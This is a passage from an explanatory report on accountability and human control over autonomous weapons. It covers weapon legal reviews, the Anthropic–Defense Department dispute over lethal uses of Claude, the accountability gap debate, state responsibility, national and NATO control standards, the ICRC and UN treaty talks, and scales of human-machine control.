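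Another defence rests on a statutory exception for the combat activities of the armed forces. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's highly automated air-defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court relied on the exception to uphold the dismissal of both claims. American courts have since disagreed about how far the exception protects contractors.

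### The weapon review, and when to repeat it

If designers are rarely held legally responsible after a weapon causes harm, it is more important to find defects beforehand. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the Protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

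A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, and whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish between military and civilian targets. Few autonomous weapons would fail these checks when judged apart from a particular use. Since a munition's lawfulness also depends on where a unit uses it, the reviewer has to know how it performs against specific objects, in different terrain and weather, and when an enemy tries to fool it. The useful result is a conditional approval, such as permission to use the munition against tracked armour in areas without farm machinery. The conditions then have to reach the commander through manuals, training and software settings.

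States review their own weapons and need not publish the results. Only a minority are known to have regular procedures. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that no state has publicly reviewed a cyber weapon that uses AI. They propose that the review panel include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in humanitarian law, and that states deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the system being ready for use. Outside experts could make it harder for a ministry to approve its own purchase uncritically. States will probably resist the deposit, since a frank account of what causes a weapon to make errors would be useful to an enemy.

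Software changes can make it unclear whether a weapon is new and needs another legal review. Suppose an enemy starts hiding troop carriers under tarpaulins and farm equipment, and engineers retrain a munition to recognise them. It now finds more disguised carriers but also strikes more tractors. The casing, warhead and name are the same, but the weapon attacks different things from the one the lawyers approved. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers this situation, because it calls for a review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons requires fresh testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, but this testing helps only if someone with legal authority reads the results.

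Repeating the whole review after every update would be impractical in a war where software changes every week, and reviewers under that pressure would soon approve everything. A workable rule is to repeat the review when an update changes what the weapon may attack, where it can operate lawfully, or how a person can stop it. A new map display would then need only ordinary testing, while the retrained munition would need another legal review. Reviewers could also set limits in advance, such as how often the software may confuse civilian vehicles with military ones on a fixed set of test images, and any version that exceeded them would automatically return for review. This does not work well for a weapon that keeps learning after release, because it may no longer match the approved version when it strikes. The safest condition for approving such a weapon is to freeze the parts that select targets.

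### A supplier that tried to limit use

A supplier can try to do more than warn. In a recent American dispute, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for defence users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but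 kept those two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for either use. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The restrictions were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

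On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

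Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute. She also accepted that the department is free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found sufficient evidence for the department's view that the armed forces might not be able to rely on Claude, given its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and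 upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The California ruling remained in effect after that decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. By September, while the litigation was still under way, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

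The department's point about authority is reasonable, because elected governments and their commanders answer for military operations, and a supplier that could switch off a capability during a battle would hold power without that responsibility. But Anthropic had no such switch for the use in dispute, and its warning about the model's reliability was the kind of information a designer ought to disclose. The warning is relevant even under the phrase "all lawful uses", because whether a use is lawful depends partly on how reliably the system performs. If the department ever gave the same model control of a weapon and it killed civilians, a prosecutor could cite Amodei's emails as evidence that officials knew of the risk. Other suppliers may learn from this to state their doubts less openly. Some lawmakers want Congress to set rules for the department's use of AI, autonomous weapons or both,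 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Legislation would at least spare suppliers and officials from having to settle such limits in contract negotiations.

### The accountability gap

Even with good warnings and a proper review, there might be nobody to hold accountable for some unlawful harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for this in *Killer Robots* (2007). He had in mind machines more sophisticated than a loitering munition, with internal states roughly like beliefs and values, which would choose their own targets and sometimes behave unpredictably. He argued that just war theory permits killing only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths. In his view, the designers are not responsible if they disclosed that the machine might err or could not have foreseen what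 it would do. The commander is not responsible because the machine chose the target, and the machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They accepted that a court could convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. For unforeseen attacks, they thought prosecutions would usually fail for lack of intent or knowledge, and most civil suits would fail because of immunity, cost and the difficulty of proving a defect. They called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

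In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman disputes Sparrow's premise that a soldier's autonomy removes responsibility from everyone else. Schieman argues that no soldier has ever been autonomous in this sense, because soldiers act for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who direct them. The main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with three others, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. The army had enlisted Green on a waiver despite his criminal record, and before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman holds that Green's guilt does not reduce the blame his leaders deserve for keeping him on duty. Likewise, those who delegate killing to a machine are to blame if they had reason to doubt that it could discriminate.

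The comparison works well for a weapon with a known defect, since Green gave plenty of warning. It works less well for Sparrow's hardest case, in which the machine has passed every reasonable test and then does something nobody foresaw. Schieman does accept that new weapons will require more foresight and competence from the people who use them, and finds it more frightening that many people might share the blame than that nobody would.

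Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), likewise spreads responsibility across the people who shape what the weapon does, including developers, commanders and the civilian officials above them. He holds each responsible for the constraints they set or failed to set. His account describes moral responsibility in a large organisation quite accurately, and it supports assigning duties beforehand, as in the table above. It is less useful to a prosecutor, who has to prove every element of a crime against each defendant separately. Heller is more sceptical of the gap itself, because soldiers who make honest mistakes also escape conviction. In the 2014 guidance, Kuptel and Williams reached a similar result more directly, since they thought existing law adequate.

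Separating accidents from carelessness makes the dispute easier to resolve. If everyone concerned took proper care and the tractor driver died anyway, the death may be a tragedy that calls for compensation, but no guilty person has escaped punishment. It is more troubling when the engineers, testers, officials and commander were each somewhat careless, but none was careless enough to be convicted. If the aim is criminal punishment, existing law is inadequate for such cases. Heller is right that machines did not create this weakness, since it arises because the law requires a guilty mind. But machines may well make it matter more, because using them spreads a decision across more people.

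### Making the state answer

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Nayak and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine performed the act.

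Attribution is much harder when a state acts through others, for example by giving loitering munitions to a militia abroad. In its 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan rebels, the International Court of Justice required the state to have "effective control" over the operation in question. Financing, organising and equipping the rebels did not meet this test, even combined with selecting their targets and planning their operation as a whole.

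State responsibility has a considerable advantage over criminal law when a state's own forces are involved. The tester's omission and the commander's failure to ask about farm traffic may each fall short of a crime, but if both people work for the armed forces, both failures are attributable to the same state. There must still be a breach of international law, which Bo and colleagues identify as a difficulty when harm is unintended. Lawyers disagree about what the rules on distinction and precautions require of people who use autonomous weapons, so they will also disagree about whether a particular malfunction amounts to a breach.

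In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation. As Nayak and colleagues summarise her argument, such harms call for state responsibility because no individual acts with the required intent. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended the idea to other weapons and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. The tractor driver's family could then receive compensation without proving that anyone had been careless.

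The *Vincennes* case gives some idea of how state compensation might work. In 1996, without admitting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the ship shot down their flight. By then the families had waited almost eight years, and Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice on their behalf. A standing scheme would be faster and would not require a government willing to sue. However, states have little reason to volunteer for one, and a rich state might come to treat payments as an ordinary cost of fighting. Compensation also does not settle whether a particular officer should keep a command.

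Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons. A state that authorised such a system would be responsible for harm it caused within the limits of the authorisation, even if no operator took part in the targeting decision. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that it had enough control over the system, measured by a score they define, and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. This exception seems misplaced because it could excuse a state for a truly unexpected malfunction, when the victims are least likely to find a guilty individual. Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Nayak and colleagues estimate that NotPetya, malicious software that spread through 65 countries in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage, and no state has been held responsible for it.

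### Whom people blame

People do not follow these legal distinctions very closely when they assign blame. In three surveys reported in *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked participants to judge a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone. About 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the artificial intelligence, and 51 per cent about the drone. Among those participants, more than 80 per cent thought the agent should launch the strike, whichever kind it was. The blame they assigned differed between the pilot and the machines, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a military structure that could justify the decision and were less inclined to see the machines that way.

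A machine can therefore attract blame that would otherwise go to people, although it cannot pay compensation or resign. Peter Kahn and colleagues found something similar in a 2012 face-to-face experiment in which a humanoid robot wrongly denied 40 students a $20 prize. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them held the robot morally accountable to some degree. The stakes were far lower than in a missile strike, but the students had suffered the loss themselves rather than reading about it.

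In an experiment at the Dutch defence ministry, Ilse Verdiesen found in 2017 that military and civilian personnel were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with human operators, and thought that using autonomous weapons showed less respect for human dignity. Nayak and colleagues cite later work by Verdiesen and Virginia Dignum in which panels from the military, foreign policy, industry and non-governmental organisations most consistently chose values including accountability, human oversight and predictability. These findings show what people want from autonomous weapons, but they are only indirect evidence of whom people would blame after an attack.

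When a person and a machine share control, the person may receive too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even with little real control, and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Automation had left them with little practice at doing so in such conditions. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' errors.

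*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) provides experimental support for part of this idea. Participants read about pedestrians killed by cars that a person and a machine controlled jointly. If only one of the two had made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. If both had, they blamed the machine less. The experiment concerned only cars, and its results might not hold for soldiers or military judges, who might react differently from members of the public.

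A 2018 crash in Arizona shows why responsibility is difficult to divide. An Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, though federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture and its supervision of its drivers. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, so the blame was not simply misplaced, but nobody else faced a criminal charge.

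The operator in the tractor case is in a similar position. He or she had a button that could cancel an attack, and after the driver's death investigators will naturally ask why nobody pressed it. If ten munitions were circling at once and the tractor appeared on the screen for two seconds, the designer who built the interface and the commander who gave one person ten munitions to watch probably made the more important decisions.

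## Finding the standard of human control that applies

Whether one operator should have been watching ten munitions depends partly on the rules of the army the battalion belongs to. International humanitarian law applies to every force in the war, but it sets no minimum level of supervision for a weapon. Governments have set their own policies instead, which their commanders must follow as orders but no other state can enforce. The ICRC and a large group of governments want stricter rules in a treaty, but those rules do not yet bind anyone.

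### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase does not require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. On this reading, the battalion commander exercised human judgment by choosing a type of target and limiting the area and time, even if the operator had no realistic chance to save the driver.

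The approval procedure is more concrete. An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development begins from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check, among other things, that the weapon is designed to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the officials expect test results, training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

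Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though the rest of the directive still applies to them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because a person has chosen the targets. Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles and the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. Loitering munitions that search for armoured vehicles fit none of these exemptions, so an American battalion could normally use them only after both approvals.

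The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an "urgent military need". The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. According to Basumallik and colleagues, earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. All of this scrutiny comes after the event, so a unit could use a weapon for weeks before Congress learned that nobody had completed the usual review.

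The directive may be about to change. The presidential memorandum's deadline for updating it was 3 September. A Just Security analysis from late July argued that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul, and that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The definitions matter to commanders because they determine which weapons need senior approval. If a new version reclassified an autonomous munition as semi-autonomous, the munition could reach a battalion with much less review.

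### What the Senate committee approved

Until 2026, Congress mostly asked the Pentagon to report on how it applied the directive. In June of that year, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own rules into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules as a framework that endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, while setting conditions on the weapons.

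The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and specifies what systems need for this:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the use of force
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
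- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

Systems would also have to comply with international law and the rules of engagement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would bar the military from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and from using AI or autonomous technology to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Such a check might have caught the desert test report in the tractor case, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's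 budget by two-thirds.

Most of the language came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its text. As introduced (U.S. Senate, 2026), the bill would require the defence secretary to categorise each system, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risk to military personnel and civilians. This is close to the scalable control that Kuptel and Williams recommended in 2014.

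Other parts of the draft drew on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Its definition includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". That qualifier could seriously weaken the requirement, because a manufacturer might argue that its munition is designed to fly without a data link, so it is not appropriate to expect anyone to stop it.

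None of these rules was law on 8 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still the committee's draft. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. Negotiators can rewrite or drop a committee's provisions before the final vote. Until Congress enacts such a rule, American commanders remain accountable under the directive.

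### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, which explains that people can be involved by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication of November 2024 on dependable AI, turns the policy into instructions for those who develop, buy and use the technology. It calls for senior officers responsible for AI across the department, and requires project teams to assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upward.

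One of the British principles calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. In the tractor case, a British commander could cite the limits on area and time as human involvement. The ministry would still have to establish how control should work, including what the operator should notice and how quickly. If nobody had worked out whether one person could supervise ten munitions over farmland, the ministry would struggle to show that it had clearly defined the means of control.

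NATO's principles are looser, partly because 30 governments had to agree on them. Allied defence ministers adopted six in October 2021, covering all military AI from logistics software to weapons. The allies committed to developing and using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and agreed that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Under the principle of governability, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had used almost the same words in its own AI principles in 2020, and the Coons–Reed bill repeats much of that wording. NATO has no approval procedure like the American one to put its principles into practice, and it cannot discipline a government that ignores them.

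Australia starts by establishing who is accountable. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, require an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, for every AI capability at each stage of its life. When a capability moves from acquisition into service, a new officer takes over and the department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first record the technology's risks, limitations and controls and communicate them to the successor. Officers can delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable themselves.

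This would help with the misleading test report. The handover should have included that every trial took place in open desert, and if it did not, an investigator would know whom to ask. The battalion commander's position is less clear. The Australian Department of Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers, and these people oversee equipment and do not usually direct attacks. The commander would still be accountable for his or her own contribution, as every defence official is, but the person with special accountability for the munition might be an official in Canberra.

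The policy is much vaguer about how much control people must have. The Accountable Officer has to ensure "an appropriate control model", and the examples range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. Risk determines which controls are proportionate. Personnel have to seek early legal advice on whether AI in a weapon requires an Article 36 review. But an officer who chose a model with little supervision, documented the reasons and trained the users might well have complied with the policy.

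### The limits that the ICRC wants

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed new binding rules that go much further than these policies. The rules would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

For the remaining weapons, it proposes a combination of limits. Forces could use them only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. States would have to restrict how long each weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack. People would also have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

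These rules would clearly forbid the battalion commander from releasing the munitions over land that farmers are working. An officer can apply that rule without knowing how the software recognises a tractor, which makes it much more practical than asking whether human judgment was "appropriate". But many battlefields contain farms, roads and villages, and an army defending its own territory cannot choose to fight somewhere empty. It might conclude that autonomous munitions would kill fewer civilians than the artillery it would otherwise use. Even if it were right, the ICRC's limits would forbid the munitions, while the artillery would remain subject to the ordinary rules.

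### The draft text of the UN expert group

States have been discussing such limits in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. From 2024 the Netherlands, which chaired the group, presented successive drafts of a "rolling text" at the group's sessions, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

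The May 2025 draft covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that their use complies with international humanitarian law. States would ensure this partly by limiting target types and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and by training operators. The draft did not include the ICRC's proposals for a general ban on targeting people and an absolute requirement that no civilians be present.

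On accountability, the draft builds on the principles that states accepted in 2019, which also rule out transferring accountability to a machine. It leaves states to decide which person in the chain of command answers for which failure, so a treaty based on it would still need something like the Australian handover rules.

In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research. But the group works by consensus, so a small number of opponents could still change the text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the group adopted a "heavily watered-down report" at its September 2026 session, after the two countries had gradually weakened the wording.

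### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to make the next decision. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year for two years. The protocol would be a treaty attached to the convention and would bind the states that joined it. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a group of seven countries wanted to move faster, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

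The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. They and most of the other participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions.

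The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs the technology, raised procedural objections and held up the agenda on the first day. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty made concessions throughout the last night. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument that had binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the text still directed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. States then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave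 the expert group 2027 and 2028 to do it.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". This claim has some merit, because the mandate now covers the instrument itself rather than only its elements. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who writes for Lex International and clearly favours a treaty, calls the new process non-committal and points out that either Russia or the United States can veto any later move to binding rules.

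The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, whether it will ban any weapons and how much human control it will require. The expert group is to recommend a legal form after it finishes drafting. Governments that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. The Geneva conference changes nothing immediately for commanders, who will probably have to rely on national policy and existing humanitarian law alone until at least 2028.

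### Why the wording is contested

Governments in Geneva disagree partly about legal form, but they have also argued for more than a decade about how to word the standard of human control. The table compares the phrases and shows whether each standard requires a person to be able to stop a weapon after its release.

| Source | Operative phrase | Ability to stop the weapon after release | Status in December 2026 |
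|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not in every case | Department policy, with waivers |
| US Senate committee | "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Required | Committee draft, not law |
| Britain | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Not in every case; prior limits may suffice | Ministry policy |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Expected when a system behaves in unintended ways | Political commitment |
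| Australia | "an appropriate control model" | Depends on the model chosen | Department policy |
| ICRC | "meaningful human control" | Required, and in time to matter | Proposal |
| UN draft of May 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Depends on context | Basis for further talks |

The American government defended the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for the UN expert group. It argued that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. For example, if a sailor had to approve each interception while 20 missiles were attacking a ship, some would probably get through. By contrast, planners may study a cruise missile's target for days, although nobody can influence the missile in its final seconds. A rule requiring a person's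 approval just before every impact would endanger the ship and add little to the planning of the cruise missile strike.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" also matters. A commander can exercise judgment before releasing a weapon, while control suggests being able to influence what happens afterwards. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", therefore fits a weapon that nobody can recall. Advocates of meaningful human control object that judgment exercised an hour before a strike does not protect someone who drives a tractor into the area ten minutes before it.

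Their main worry about "appropriate" is that it sets no minimum. The appropriate level of human judgment after release could be none, and the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate and when to waive the review. The word also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, because if no document gives a number or a method, an investigator could defend almost any answer about whether assigning ten munitions to one operator was appropriate. Even a commander who took great care has little protection, since a superior could decide after a public outcry that the level had been inappropriate.

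Requiring "meaningful" human control does not settle the standard by itself. Supporters of the phrase mean that a person must have enough information, time and power to actually control the attack, but governments can endorse it while disagreeing about how much is enough. An army can also comply in form only, by having an operator approve whatever the system recommends. Just Security warns in a separate article that people who are nominally in control may trust an AI system too much, even when the evidence contradicts it.

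The choice of adjective seems to matter less than the conditions attached to it. The Senate committee kept "appropriate" but listed what a system must allow people to do, which makes the word more specific than "meaningful" would be without such a list. A standard can set fixed minimum conditions and allow flexibility above them, as military organisations routinely do for weapons safety. Choosing the minimum is harder. Requiring a working data link at all times would exclude munitions wherever the enemy jams communications. That seems right over farmland in the daytime, but too strict against warships in an empty stretch of sea. The ICRC partly avoids this problem by proposing limits on where autonomous weapons may operate, though it also asks for timely intervention. A government that wants the minimum to vary with risk needs a method for grading missions, which neither "appropriate" nor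 "meaningful" provides.

### When partners apply different standards

Allies often fight together under different rules, which already worries people in Washington. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) quotes a description of the Senate measure as a response to "a public and allied concern" about American legal and ethical exposure. NATO members also disagreed at the Geneva conference, where Belgium was among the seven leading advocates of a protocol that the United States opposed.

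Suppose an American battalion releases the ten munitions while serving under a British brigade commander, and a Belgian drone unit supplies the images. The Pentagon has given the munitions both approvals. The British commander must be satisfied that the human involvement suits the setting. Suppose also that Belgium has adopted the ICRC's limits as national policy, so its forces may not assist an autonomous attack where civilians are present. The same mission is then permissible for the Americans, debatable for the British and forbidden for the Belgians.

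Coalitions have ways of handling such conflicts. A government can attach caveats to the use of its troops. It can also post an officer, often called a red-card holder, to the joint headquarters with the power to refuse missions on its behalf. This works well when the officer has a list of targets to examine. With an autonomous weapon, the officer would have to judge a target profile, an area and a time limit before anyone knew what the weapon would strike. That would require test data, which the Americans might not want to share even with an ally.

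The treaty on cluster munitions is a precedent for handling deeper disagreements. Britain, Australia and Belgium have joined it and the United States has not. Article 21 allows members to take part in operations with non-members that may use the weapons, but a member must not expressly request their use when it alone chooses the munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the United States stayed out of would probably need a similar clause. The clause would spare a Belgian drone crew from legal trouble merely for serving in the coalition, and would let the coalition benefit from weapons that some of its members had renounced.

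Differences in national policy do not necessarily make a state responsible under international law. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for its assistance if the act would also be wrongful had the assisting state committed it. Belgium would have broken its own policy by supplying the images, but it would not have assisted a wrongful act if the strike was lawful under humanitarian law.

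The British brigade commander is in the most awkward position, because coalition commanders can usually direct foreign units but must leave discipline to the units' own governments. The commander could forbid the release or order that no operator supervise more than two munitions, but American superiors would decide, under the American standard, whether to punish the battalion commander. The surest remedy is to agree beforehand on shared conditions in the operation's rules of engagement, including which areas are closed to autonomous attack and who may grant exceptions.

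If the Americans refuse conditions they find too burdensome, the brigade commander can send their battalion to a sector without civilians. The commander could also keep the Belgian images out of the attack. That would formally satisfy Belgian policy, but it could make the strike more dangerous, because the Americans would know less about who was working in the fields.

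## Choosing the level of control for a mission

A commander ordered to exercise "appropriate" human judgment still has to decide whether the operator picks each target, approves the software's choices or only watches for mistakes. National standards mostly leave this decision to the people who plan the mission. Researchers have built scales that name the options, but to choose one for a particular attack, a commander needs more information, above all about who else is in the area.

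### Scales of control

The simplest scale has three positions, which Wood (2026) defines in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. A person in the loop takes a direct part in each decision. A person on the loop can override the machine at any time, but the machine does not wait for approval. A person out of the loop, or "off the loop" in Wood's wording, can neither guide nor stop the machine after release. The operator in the tractor case is on the loop, but only while the data link works. If the enemy jams the link ten minutes into the mission, the operator is out of the loop for the remaining twenty minutes, even though nobody chose that level of control.

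Engineers have used finer scales for decades. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised one with ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines, and Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without giving the person a chance to veto. It informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it does everything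 without involving the person.

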